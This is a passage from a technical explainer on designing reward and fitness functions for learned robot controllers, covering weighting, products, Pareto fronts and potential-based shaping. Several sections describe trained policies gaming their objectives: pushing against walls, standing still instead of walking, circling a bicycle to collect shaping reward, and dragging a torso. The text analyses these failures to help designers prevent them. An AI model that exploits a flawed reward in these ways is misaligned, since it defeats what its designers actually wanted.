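The seven classes lie along a single scale. In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai instead describe functions along three axes, which they collectively call fitness space.

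The functional–behavioural axis describes whether an objective function scores the causes of behaviour or its effects. One team used a functional measure for a walking robot, scoring how closely the frequency and amplitude of its controller's oscillations matched a desired pattern. A behavioural measure would be the distance covered. If a worn wheel makes a wheeled robot drift, a purely functional score won't change but a behavioural score will, so the search can compensate for the wear. However, using a behavioural score may also produce a robot that crawls when the designer wanted it to walk.

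This use of "behavioural" conflicts with the meaning the word has in the seven classes:

| Quantity | Nelson and colleagues | Floreano and Urzelai |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation frequency of the leg controller | behavioural | functional, internal |
| State of the motors | behavioural | behavioural, internal |
| Distance covered | aggregate | behavioural, external |

A quantity is internal if the robot can measure it with its own equipment, such as its battery level, and external if only an outside observer can, such as its exact distance from an obstacle. In simulation the program has access to both, but if training continues on the physical robot, the designer has to install a camera or positioning system to measure external quantities. Floreano and Urzelai also warn that a function written from an observer's point of view may demand behaviour that the robot's sensors and motors cannot produce.

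A robot can measure a quantity that its policy never receives. In one experiment, a sensor under the robot read the colour of the floor, and a computer used the reading to calculate fitness, but the controller never received it. When the controllers were moved to a larger robot, the score was computed using a laser positioning system, so nearly the same measure now depended on equipment outside the robot.

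The third axis, explicit–implicit, describes how many constraints the designer imposes, which can be roughly judged by the number of components in the function. The implicit end includes simulations in which organisms reproduce whenever their energy passes a threshold, with no separate score.

Floreano and Urzelai compare two imaginary functions for a walking robot:

f₁ = 2a + b × d

f₂ = c + d

In these functions, *a* measures how well the legs' oscillations match a set frequency, *b* is the distance covered, *c* is the state of the motors, and *d* comes from a bump sensor under the belly and is highest when the belly is off the floor. The function f₁ is more functional, more external and more explicit than f₂. It should produce efficient gaits of a particular kind, but it may need a larger population, more generations and equipment to measure distance. The function f₂ uses only the robot's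 own sensors and would work on many robots, but the robot might move its legs without getting anywhere.

Fitness space ranks functions along an axis but doesn't measure how far apart they are. A function can also be better on one axis and worse on another. Distance covered is a good measure of the result, but a physical robot has trouble measuring it on its own. The Khepera function needs only the robot's own motors and sensors, but it measures behavior instead of the result. In simulation this conflict disappears, because results are no harder to score than behavior.

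### Whether prior knowledge helps the search

Few experiments have varied only the fitness function. In *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, Divband Soorati and Hamann (2015) compared functions from four of the seven classes on tasks that included obstacle avoidance, goal homing and periodic goal homing, in which the robot must repeatedly return to a goal. They evolved the controllers in simulation with NEAT, an algorithm that changes a neural network's structure as well as its weights. They compared the classes by how quickly the search converged and how well the best controllers could adapt. They concluded that building in more prior knowledge can make a task easier. They also advised researchers to pay more attention to the class of function when comparing studies, since success with a function that contains a lot of prior knowledge may be weak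 evidence about the search algorithm.

An earlier box-pushing experiment in Nelson and colleagues' survey points the other way. Its experimenters evolved separate populations of 30 controllers with four functions, and all four populations converged within 250 generations. The simplest function, which also contained the least prior knowledge, reportedly gave the best controllers:

F = (distance the box moved) − ½ × (final distance between box and robot)

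Another of the four functions rewarded the robot for strong front-sensor readings and for turning its wheels quickly at equal speeds. A robot could score highly by pushing against a wall, without ever touching the box. Building knowledge of the solution into the function helps only if that knowledge is correct, and here the simpler measure left less room for error. However, according to the survey, the difference was not statistically reliable, and the experimenters demonstrated only the controllers from the simplest function on a physical robot.

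In *An Empirical Study for Fitness Function Selection in Fuzzy Logic Controllers*, Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis found almost no difference between three fitness functions for a wheeled robot that had to reach a target among obstacles. The aggregate function scored how close the robot came to the target, the behavioural function scored speed and clear space around the sensors, and the tailored function combined closeness with clear space. They ran 80 generations with each function and rated the best controller from each on distance, time, clearance and speed, for a maximum total of 4. The average totals over four tests were 3.786 for aggregate, 3.737 for behavioural and 3.790 for tailored.

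The behavioural function didn't include the target, yet its best controller came within 65 millimetres of it in the first test, compared with 64 for the aggregate function. This was possible because an expert had already written the controller's rules, which took the heading error as an input. Evolution adjusted only the numerical boundaries of terms such as "close" and "far left", so it didn't have to find out how to reach a target. The experiment shows that the objective function may matter little when the controller already contains most of the solution.

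It is also a weak test of the classes. Under the later survey's definitions, a graded score for closeness to the target is tailored, so two of the three functions belong to the same class. The published measurements for the second and third tests are also identical, but the efficiency scores calculated from them differ, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

Different teams have used different scoring methods for a task in which a robot had to find a peg in an arena, pick it up and drop it outside. In 1997 Stefano Nolfi used a very elaborate scoring procedure that, according to Nelson and colleagues, allowed only one overall solution to evolve. After 1,000 generations the best controllers succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts, both in simulation and on the physical robot. A later team scored only the time left when the robot finished. It started the robot with the peg in its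 gripper for the first 100 generations, put the peg directly in front of it for the next 400, and used random starting positions for the last 100. The resulting controllers could do the whole task, though the team tested them only in simulation.

The elaborate score was not necessary, but the second team still had to know that a robot should learn to drop the peg before learning to find it. The team put that knowledge into the starting positions instead of the score.

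Even a score based purely on results may work with one kind of controller and fail with another. Floreano and Urzelai had a Khepera robot cross an arena to switch on a light and then return to a grey area beneath the light. The robot's fitness was the fraction of 500 control steps it spent on the grey area with the light on, so a robot that never completed the sequence scored zero. Controllers whose connections changed during the trial reached about 0.6, and those with a separately evolved, fixed strength for each connection reached about 0.5. When all the connections into a neuron had to share one fixed strength, every controller scored zero throughout the search. A designer who had tried only this last type might have concluded that the fitness function was at fault.

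Nelson and colleagues note that most experiments that failed to produce a working controller were probably never published, so we can't tell from the published successes how often aggregate functions fail. Most of the tasks were also simple, and the most complex behaviours in the survey combined only three or four basic skills. In a locomotion task, even a random gait may move the robot a few centimetres, which gives the search something to select.

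### Whether prior knowledge confines the search

A function that scores how a robot behaves gives a lower score to a robot that does the task in a way the function doesn't reward, and selection may remove that robot. The Khepera function, for example, would mark down a robot that avoided every wall by driving in gentle curves. Nelson and colleagues argue that such functions mostly optimise strategies that people have already designed. In one experiment with an eight-legged robot, the function specified the correct response to an obstacle on the left, an obstacle on the right, a collision and a clear path, which they describe as programming a known solution in a roundabout way. The search still took 3,500 generations, 10 to 100 times as many as most similar experiments, although walking on eight legs may account for some of that.

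Some behavioural terms restrict the search less. For example, rewarding a robot for continuing to move forward after a forward command penalises driving into walls without specifying how to avoid them. The designer has to know what good driving looks like, but not which sensor reading should produce which turn.

Scoring only results leaves the search free to find better solutions than people have designed. For a four-legged Sony AIBO robot, one team scored average speed alone and evolved gaits 20 per cent faster than the best hand-tuned ones. But the team evolved only 12 numbers that set the gait, so the robot had much less freedom than one would expect from the simple score.

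An unexpected solution can also be a poor one. In the light-switching experiment, the robots with fixed connections drove in loops that happened to cross both the switch and the grey area. This strategy depended on the geometry of the arena. On the larger robot, these controllers averaged 0.07, compared with 0.32 for those with changing connections.

How much confinement matters depends on what the designer wants. Nelson and colleagues rank functions by how much the robot learns for itself because they hope to use evolution for tasks that people don't know how to solve. A designer who already knows a safe gait may want the search to stay close to it. Even then, a simple function has the advantage of being easier to design. Shannon, Nehaniv and Phon-Amnuaisuk (2021), in *Cartpole Problem with PDL and GP Using Multi-objective Fitness Functions*, point out that a function written for one particular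 solution gives the search more feedback but takes more work to design. They therefore compared a simple function with a more detailed one on balancing a pole on a moving cart. They expected no benefit from inventive solutions on this task, so any disadvantage of the simple function would be at its largest.

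## Writing and weighting the terms

An objective function for balancing a pole can be very short, but a designer who wants a humanoid to climb stairs and cross stepping stones usually has to combine many measures. Most designers multiply each measure by a weight and add the results. The weights are hard to choose because they determine how much the robot should give up on one measure to do better on another.

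### A complete reward for a walking humanoid

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, list every term and weight in the reward they used to train a 90-centimetre humanoid in simulation. The robot receives commands for its forward, sideways and turning speeds and has to follow them over stairs, narrow planks and stepping stones. The reward has 11 terms:

| Term | Value at each step | Weight | Purpose |
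|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | exp(−‖e‖²/σ²) | +2 | Match the commanded forward and sideways speed |
| Turning | The same formula, with e as the error in turning speed | +2 | Match the commanded turning speed |
| Posture | exp(−2‖g‖²) + 0.1 exp(−‖g‖) | +1 | Keep the torso upright |
| Speed band | 1 if forward speed is 0.3 to 1.5 times the command, otherwise 0 | +1.5 | Keep moving forward |
| Unwanted contact | Number of body parts, other than the feet, in contact with a force above 1 newton | −2 | Touch the terrain only with the feet |
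| Joint limits | Number of joints near a limit and moving towards it | −10 | Protect the joints |
| Footholds | Share of each standing foot that hangs over a drop of more than 0.1 metres, added over both feet | −1 | Avoid holes and edges |
| Heading | Size of the heading error | −1 | Face the commanded way |
| Wrong direction | Speed in the direction opposite to the command | −1 | Avoid moving backwards |
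| Jerkiness | ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² | −0.1 | Change motor commands smoothly |
| Hard landings | Fading total of foot acceleration above 30 m/s² | −0.01 | Put the feet down softly |

Here e is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity, and σ is the tolerance, written as w earlier. The posture term uses g, the horizontal part of the gravity direction measured in the torso's frame, which is zero when the torso is upright. The policy's output at step t is aₜ.

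Because the terms differ in scale, comparing each penalty with the maximum reward per step, 2 + 2 + 1.1 + 1.5 = 6.6, is more useful than comparing the weights. Leaning 30 degrees lowers the posture term from 1.1 to 0.67, a small loss. Moving one joint towards a nearby limit subtracts 10, more than the robot can earn in that step, so this penalty works almost like a prohibition.

The penalty for hard landings has the smallest weight, but that weight multiplies accelerations, which are large numbers. Suppose a foot's acceleration on landing is 130 m/s² for one time step, which is 100 above the threshold. The robot loses 1 point in that time step and smaller amounts in the ones that follow, because the penalty fades over about 0.06 seconds. At 50 time steps a second, the total loss is about 3.5 points. Chen and colleagues spread the penalty out so that the policy learns to slow each foot before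 it touches the ground.

Squaring the jerkiness term penalizes sudden changes more than gradual ones. Changing one motor's command by 1 unit in a single step adds a penalty of 0.1, but spreading the same change evenly over ten steps adds only 0.01 in total.

This reward has no term for effort. *SSR* (2026), another humanoid system, has one with a weight of −0.6:

effort = average over motors of (τ/τ_max)²

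where τ is a motor's torque and τ_max is its maximum. Running every motor at half its maximum torque costs 0.15 per step. A separate term deducts 6 times the share of motors that exceed their maximum. Such penalties matter most on hardware, where violent motions damage motors and often fail to work as they did in simulation.

Designers also use the same measure for opposite purposes. Many rewards score how long a foot stays in the air before it lands, using max(t − t₀, 0), where t is the time in the air and t₀ is a threshold. *SSR* weights this term at −2 with a threshold of 0.4 seconds, which discourages long steps. *Around the World* (2026), which trains a 270-gram four-legged robot, weights it at +1.2 with a threshold of 0.5 seconds, which encourages them. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) uses an air-time reward to try to make humanoids step instead of shuffle. A designer who borrows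 a term called "feet air time" also has to check its sign and threshold.

The 11-term reward is only for walking. It deducts 2 points whenever a hand or knee touches the terrain, but the finished robot also has to use its hands to vault over boxes. Chen and colleagues train skills like vaulting with other rewards.

### When standing still outscores walking

The value of σ affects whether the robot walks at all. Setting it to 0.5 metres per second gives the speed term from the first section's example, exp(−e²/0.25). A robot standing still has an error equal to the commanded speed, so it earns exp(−4), or 0.02, when the command is 1 metre per second and exp(−0.36), or 0.70, when the command is 0.3 metres per second.

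Suppose that penalties for effort, jerkiness and hard landings subtract 0.35 per step from the score for walking and nothing from the score for standing still. A robot that walks perfectly then scores 0.65 per step. That is far more than it would score by standing still when the command is 1 metre per second. When the command is 0.3 metres per second, standing still scores higher than even this perfect walk, whereas in the first section it scored higher only than a walk that ended in a fall.

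Standing still wins whenever the penalties for walking exceed

1 − exp(−v²/0.25)

where v is the commanded speed. With penalties of 0.35, this happens at any command below about 0.33 metres per second. At 0.1 metres per second, penalties of just 0.04 are enough to make standing still the better policy.

The table shows what several repairs would do at a commanded speed of 0.3 metres per second.

| Change to the reward | Standing still | Walking perfectly |
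|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Cut the penalties to 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Narrow σ to 0.25 m/s | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Divide the error by the commanded speed | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Add 0.75 for moving at roughly the right speed | 0.70 | 1.40 |

The simplest fix is to cut the penalties or raise the weight on speed, but this makes the robot's movements rougher and still fails for very slow commands. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, start with small penalties and raise them as the robot learns to stay upright longer. This lets the search find a way of walking before the penalties become large. However, if the penalties eventually reach 0.35, standing still becomes the best policy again at slow speeds, and the robot may go back to it.

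Narrowing σ reduces the reward for standing still, but it also makes walking harder to learn. *Around the World* uses exp(−e²/0.005), a σ of about 0.07 metres per second. With a command of 0.3 metres per second, a robot standing still would earn practically nothing, and one creeping forward at 0.1 metres per second would earn only 0.0003. A search that starts from standing still would get almost no signal that creeping is better. A designer can avoid this by adding a wide curve to the narrow one, much as Chen and colleagues add two curves in their posture term.

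The notation for this setting also varies, with some papers writing the denominator as σ and others as σ². A designer who copies "σ = 0.25" from a paper that uses σ into code that squares it will accidentally halve the tolerance.

If the designer divides the error by the commanded speed, standing still earns 0.02 at every commanded speed. *MPC-Injection* (Xing, Ree and Plancher, 2026) uses such a ratio for a simulated two-legged walker. The paper's reward rises linearly from 1/6 for standing still to 1 for reaching the commanded speed, whatever that speed is. A ratio needs a separate rule for a command of zero, when the robot should stand.

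Chen and colleagues added their speed-band term because of a similar problem. On stepping stones and balance beams, robots trained with only the exponential speed term stopped in front of the obstacle to avoid falling and never crossed. A reward for reaching a goal would have encouraged them to move forward, but the physical robot cannot track its position. The speed-band term gives the full bonus at any speed from 0.3 to 1.5 times the commanded speed, so the robot can slow down to climb without losing reward.

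The 0.75 bonus in the table keeps the ratio between their two weights. It solves the standing problem but can lead to creeping. At 0.09 metres per second, the bottom of the band, the robot would get 1.59 before penalties: 0.84 for speed and 0.75 from the bonus. If the penalties at that speed total less than 0.19, it scores higher than it would by walking perfectly.

Any reward for movement should depend on the command, since a robot sometimes has to stand still. *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026) turns on its air-time reward only when the commanded speed is above a threshold. Seo and colleagues set the commanded speed to zero 20 per cent of the time, so that the robot learns to stand instead of stepping on the spot.

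### Sums, products and limits

Multiplying the terms instead of adding them makes it harder for a high score on one to make up for a very low score on another. But multiplying alone doesn't stop standing still from outscoring walking. If the designer multiplies the speed term by 1 minus the penalties, perfect walking at 0.3 metres per second scores 1 × 0.65 = 0.65 and standing still scores 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, just as before.

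Multiplying the terms helps when the unwanted behaviour makes one of them zero, which is why a motionless robot scored zero on the Khepera function in the previous section. If the function had added its three terms instead, the same robot would have scored 1.9 out of a possible 3 for standing still in the open.

A product calculated at every step also requires the robot to do several things at once. Suppose one robot spends half a trial pushing at full speed against a wall and the other half standing in the open. Another drives at half speed throughout, with a clearance score of 0.5. Both average 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for clearance, so a sum gives them the same score. The average product is 0 for the first robot and 0.25 for the second.

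The disadvantage is that a zero in one factor hides progress on the others. A robot that learns to steer but can't yet move will still score zero. Weighting a factor also doesn't change how a product ranks policies, because doubling one factor doubles every policy's score. A designer who wants a factor to matter more has to raise it to a power.

If the designer doesn't want to trade a requirement off against others, they can end the episode as soon as the robot violates it. Chen and colleagues do this instead of using an explicit penalty for falling. The episode ends if the torso touches something with a force above 1 newton or the robot's body accelerates at more than 40 m/s². If the robot tilts more than 63 degrees, the episode has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, which gives the robot two seconds on average to recover its balance.

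Ending an episode when the robot falls takes away the reward it would have received afterwards, so the penalty for falling changes during training as the reward per step changes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot receiving 6 points per step loses about 600 points by falling, while one receiving 0.5 loses about 50. If the reward per step is negative, falling increases the robot's total reward, as in the earlier example of a walking robot with large penalties. Seo and colleagues end the episode when any part other than a foot touches the ground, and they also give a small reward at every step for staying up.

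An explicit penalty for termination can be large from the start. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* gives termination a weight of −1,000 for one of its robots, equal in size to the reward for 400 steps of perfect velocity tracking. But a very strict termination rule can leave the robot with little experience of difficult situations. Chen and colleagues therefore let a random 10 per cent of their simulated robots continue after hitting something.

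Another option is to keep the limit separate from the score, as in the earlier example of the fastest walk with falls in at most 1 per cent of episodes. If J_speed is the expected speed score, J_fall the rate of falls and d the limit, a standard method is to maximise

J_speed − λ(J_fall − d)

and to raise λ when the robot falls too often and lower it when the robot falls less often than the limit allows. At any moment this is an ordinary weighted sum, but the designer chooses the limit, which has a clear meaning, and the algorithm finds the weight.

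There is less experimental evidence for choosing between penalties and limits than for choosing between sums and products. Seo and colleagues, for example, varied the learning algorithm, the terrain and the strength of pushes, but kept the same rule for ending an episode. Trianni and López-Ibáñez compared a product with several weighted sums, as part of a wider test of whether to combine objectives at all.

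### What a weighted sum can't reach

Scalarisation means combining several objectives into one number before the search begins. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe why this is difficult for a humanoid pushing a heavy object. The humanoid must walk, keep its balance, make contact and push smoothly, and giving any of these objectives too much weight destabilises its behaviour.

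The alternative is to keep the objectives separate and look for policies that offer different trade-offs. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Switching from a policy on the front to one that is better on one objective always means doing worse on another.

Suppose a robot has three possible gaits, each scored from 0 to 1 for speed and for gentleness:

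| Gait | Speed | Gentleness | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 1 | 0 | γ | 0 |
| Stand | 0 | 1 | 1 − γ | 0 |
| Walk | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Sprinting, standing and walking are all on the Pareto front. The weighted sum gives speed a weight of γ and gentleness a weight of 1 − γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Either γ or 1 − γ must be at least 0.5, so sprinting or standing always scores higher than walking, whatever the value of γ. Walking ranks first if the objective is the product of speed and gentleness, or if the search maximises speed while keeping gentleness above 0.3.

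On a graph of the two objectives, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means pushing this line outwards until it touches the last available point. If the front curves inwards, that last point is never inside the dent, so no weighting selects the points there. If the walk scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would lie beyond the line between the other two gaits, and any γ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

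A policy that tosses a coin at the start of each episode and then either sprints or stands would average 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than the walk. But a designer who wants every episode to be reasonably fast and gentle wouldn't accept it, and the averages alone don't show that each episode meets only one objective.

Trying many weights doesn't fully solve the problem even when the front has no dents, because evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced policies. Trianni and López-Ibáñez think these geometric limits may not matter much in evolutionary robotics, where the front often has no dents and designers don't need a perfectly even spread. They test whether keeping objectives separate helps in practice.

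### The maze and flocking experiments

Their first experiment repeated the Khepera task with a different robot in simulation. The robot had to drive around a looping maze with left and right turns and both wide and narrow corners. At each step, the simulator computed a score Ω for driving fast and straight and a score Φ for staying away from walls:

Ω = ½(|l| + |r|) × (1 − ½|l − r|)

Φ = 1 − s

where l and r are the wheel speeds, scaled from −1 to 1, and s is again the strongest proximity reading.

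Trianni and López-Ibáñez evolved controllers using the average product of Ω and Φ, weighted sums of their averages, and the two averages as separate objectives. They ran each version 20 times with the same evolutionary algorithm, except for how it selected parents. With separate objectives, the algorithm favoured controllers that increased the area of the graph dominated by the population, which rewards new trade-offs as well as high scores.

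| Objective | What usually evolved |
|---|---|
| Product of Ω and Φ | Fast driving that avoided walls |
| Sum, γ = 0.2 | Staying away from walls without travelling |
| Sum, γ = 0.4 or 0.5 | Fast driving that avoided walls |
| Sum, γ = 0.6 or 0.8 | Fast driving with no avoidance |
| Ω and Φ kept separate | All of these, and also following a wall around the maze |

Here γ is the weight on speed. To help explain the results with made-up numbers, suppose a good driver averages 0.8 for Ω and 0.7 for Φ. At γ = 0.2 it scores 0.72, while a robot standing still in the open scores about 0.8. At γ = 0.8 it scores 0.78, while a robot pushing against a wall at full speed scores 0.8. In both cases the function gives the wrong behaviour the higher score.

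At γ = 0.6, the good driver would score 0.76 and the robot pushing against the wall only 0.6, but the search still mostly found fast robots that ignored walls. Trianni and López-Ibáñez describe this behaviour as a local optimum. Small changes to the controller lowered its score, so the search stayed there even though better controllers existed. Checking that a function ranks a few behaviours correctly would not reveal this problem.

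Keeping the objectives separate gave no advantage on the original product score. Trianni and López-Ibáñez did find an advantage when they measured how much of the maze each robot visited, which had not been part of any objective. Every controller evolved with the product covered less than 20 per cent. These robots avoided walls by quickly turning on the spot, always in the same direction, and got trapped in part of the maze. The weighted sums occasionally produced a robot that explored well. A large share of the controllers evolved with separate objectives explored well, because they followed a wall at a slightly lower speed.

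A similar product of terms did lead to exploration in the original Khepera experiment, so the robot and the arena must determine whether driving fast and clear of obstacles takes the robot around the whole loop.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the product, because a designer working in a simulator could easily have added the distance travelled around the maze to the score. Trianni and López-Ibáñez deliberately used only quantities that the physical robot could measure. Their result shows that separate objectives can produce useful behaviour that the designer forgot to ask for, but the designer still has to recognise it among the finished controllers.

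In the second experiment, ten simulated robots had to move as a flock. They started in random positions inside a circle with a radius of 1 metre. The motion score was the distance travelled by the centre of the group, divided by the greatest distance a robot could travel in the time. The cohesion score was

max(0, 1 − average distance from the centre / greatest distance tolerated)

and the simulator computed it only at the end. Again, Trianni and López-Ibáñez compared separate objectives with weighted sums, using the same five weights and 20 runs for each.

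For most combinations of motion and cohesion, the method with separate objectives reached that combination, or a better one, in at least 12 more runs out of 20 than the equally weighted sum did. The weighted sum often produced robots that stayed close together and didn't go anywhere, which is the standing problem again. This happened in some runs even when motion had a weight of 0.8. The robots began close together, so they could score well on cohesion without moving, and the first attempts to move probably scattered them.

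The best weighted-sum runs were about as good as the best runs with separate objectives, so a weighted sum could find good solutions. The main difference was reliability, since every run with separate objectives found at least one controller with reasonably good motion and cohesion. The weighted sums also required 100 runs to cover five weights, compared with 20 runs with separate objectives.

A third experiment, on robots that had to cooperate, used a second objective to help the search get started. Trianni and López-Ibáñez also cite another researcher's earlier study, which found no significant difference in performance between the two methods on a task that combined guarding a robot with collecting objects, but found that repeating the search for each set of weights took more computation.

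One drawback of separate objectives is that the search is spread over many trade-offs. If the designer already has a good single function, using it directly may give better results for the same number of generations. The method also becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. If 100 policies had independent random scores on two objectives, about 5 of them would be undominated. With 11 objectives, at least 95 would be, leaving almost no basis for selecting among them.

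A designer with a long list of terms can first sort them into a few groups. In reinforcement learning, *SSR* learns separate estimates of how much an action improves walking and how much it improves the choice of footholds. It still combines them in a weighted sum, with weights of 1 and 0.25, but the designer can change the balance between the two groups with one number.

### How many terms a robot needs

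Seo and colleagues report that rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune. They used fewer than 10. Their terms reward matching the commanded speeds, lifting the feet to a suitable height and not falling. They penalise leaning, jerky commands, extreme joint positions, and feet that cross or point in different directions. With this reward, two kinds of humanoid learned in 15 minutes, on one graphics card, to walk over rough ground while being pushed. The controllers also worked on the physical robots.

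This shows that a long list isn't necessary, but other parts of the training also helped. Episodes ended when the robot fell, the penalties grew gradually, and the training data included mirror images of each movement to encourage a symmetrical walk. *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. Its reward uses only readings from the robot's acceleration and rotation sensor, since a physical humanoid can't easily measure its own speed. With mirrored data and stiffer joint control, simulated humanoids learned to walk from 14 minutes of experience. Without those two changes, they fell far more often and needed over an hour.

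A reward can also have too few terms. Xing and colleagues trained the two-legged walker with a reward that measured only its speed, and it learned to drag its torso along the ground. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with two terms, one for matching the commanded speed and one for moving forward, and it learned to vibrate its legs. Both robots scored about as well as robots that walked properly, so a longer search with the same reward would probably not have changed their behaviour.

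Xing and colleagues corrected this without adding any terms. They wrote a conventional walking controller and mixed its recorded movements into the learning data, where they made up 25 per cent of the total. The four-legged robot then learned a regular trot in all five training runs. Its typical speed error was 0.067 metres per second at a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.091 for a robot trained with 21 tuned terms.

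That comparison covers one commanded speed, and the 21-term reward also produced a stable walk on the physical robot, although the robot's feet hit the ground rather hard. The shorter reward relied on a conventional controller with its own cost function, including terms for energy, which someone also had to write. Xing and colleagues say that setting up a controller took them less than half a day, using existing software.

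*OmniRetarget* (2025) uses only five reward terms to train a humanoid to copy recorded movements while handling objects. It needs few terms because the recordings already specify how the robot should move. According to the paper, earlier systems needed many extra terms to make up for errors in their recordings.

Researchers may also blame a long reward for problems with the learning algorithm. Sample-efficient algorithms that reuse old data had often done worse on legged robots than the standard method, and some researchers had redesigned their rewards to get good results from them. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) left the standard rewards unchanged and corrected the algorithm. They limited the motor commands to a sensible range, made the first random movements smaller, and stopped treating the end of the allotted time as a failure. They also let the effects of a reward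 spread more quickly to earlier steps. With these changes, the algorithm matched the standard method on all seven robots they tested.

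## Helping the search get started

An objective function can rank finished policies correctly and still be useless at the start of a search. Suppose a robot scores 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and a random policy completes it once in a million episodes. A population of 100 policies that evolves for 300 generations, with one episode per policy in each generation, runs 30,000 episodes. The expected number of successes is 0.03, so about 97 searches in 100 never produce a success. In those searches, every policy scores zero, so the algorithm picks parents at random and the policies don't improve.

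The difficulty of getting the search started is called the bootstrap problem. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (Matteini, 2018) describes it as the main cause of failure on complex tasks.

More simulation can get the search started if random policies succeed often enough. If a random policy succeeds once in a million episodes, the search needs about 693,000 episodes for an even chance of at least one success. That is nearly 7,000 generations of 100 policies, but only about 170 rounds on a system that simulates 4,096 robots at once. At one success in a billion episodes, the same system needs about 170,000 rounds. The success also has to be repeatable. If a policy succeeded only because it happened to start next to the goal, its offspring will probably score zero again.

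In *Shaping in Practice*, Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017) measured how much of a real search space was flat. They built a hopping leg whose controller had only two adjustable numbers, the midpoint and size of the hip's swing. The reward was the leg's average speed, or zero if it did something that might damage it, such as land on its ankle. Only 20 per cent of the settings they mapped earned any reward. Their algorithm made small changes to the two numbers, compared the results and moved in the better direction. When they started it in the flat region, where nearby settings all earned zero, it wandered at random.

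Robot controllers usually have many more than two numbers to set. If a controller had nine pairs of numbers, and each pair independently had to fall within the right 20 per cent of its possible settings, a random setting of the whole controller would earn a reward about once in two million tries.

A very simple reward doesn't always cause this problem. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a program that learned to balance a simulated bicycle from only a penalty for falling. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average the program fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds. All the early rides ended in a fall, but the longer ones earned a better return because discounting reduces a later penalty, so the program could start improving right away.

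When early policies all score the same, the designer can give partial credit, start with an easier version of the task, or add a second objective. It matters whether such an addition only helps the search (a process helper) or also changes which policy is best (a goal refiner). *Beyond black-box optimization*, a review by Doncieux and Mouret, notes that some process helpers need no knowledge of how to solve the task. One is novelty search, which rewards behaviour the search hasn't produced before. Partial credit, easier starting tasks and second objectives usually require such knowledge.

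### Partial credit and the circling bicycle

A leg that falls over immediately and one that hops on the spot both have an average speed of zero, but Heim and colleagues point out that the hopping leg has arguably solved part of the problem. Partial credit gives the hopping leg a higher score. For a robot that has to reach a goal, the obvious way to give partial credit is to reward it for getting closer.

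Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Circling scored well because the bicycle was rewarded for the half of each lap that took it towards the goal and not penalized for the other half. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the reward is 1 point per metre gained. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away, so each lap earns about 60 points. After 17 laps, the circling bicycle has outscored one that rides straight to the goal, and it can keep going. A bonus for arriving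 would only increase the number of laps it needs to get ahead.

Randløv and Alstrøm meant the shaping reward to help the search without changing its goal, but it made riding in circles the better policy. It may also have been unnecessary. About 20 years later, other researchers using newer algorithms trained a single policy, without shaping, to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a target.

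### Potential-based shaping

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. Their remedy is to take away as much for moving away from the goal as the robot earned for moving towards it. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

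F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a robot starts 10 steps from a goal and earns 100 points for reaching it. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or after 1,600 steps. The table compares a bonus of 1 point for each step towards the goal with a potential equal to minus the number of steps left to the goal, both without discounting.

| Trajectory | Task reward | With the bonus | With the potential |
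|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Steps back and forth | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus makes stepping back and forth the best policy by a wide margin. The potential adds 1 point for each step forward and subtracts 1 point for each step backward.

The proof that this works in general only requires adding up the extra rewards. In an episode of three steps, with Φ₀ to Φ₃ as the potentials of the four states the robot passes through, they come to

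(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this telescoping. For an episode of T steps, the sum is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the first term disappears. It also disappears if episodes never end, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γ^T shrinks towards zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the robot's starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

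The argument also applies from any later state. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the robot can get after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the action, so the best action stays the same. Policies that were close to optimal also stay just as close.

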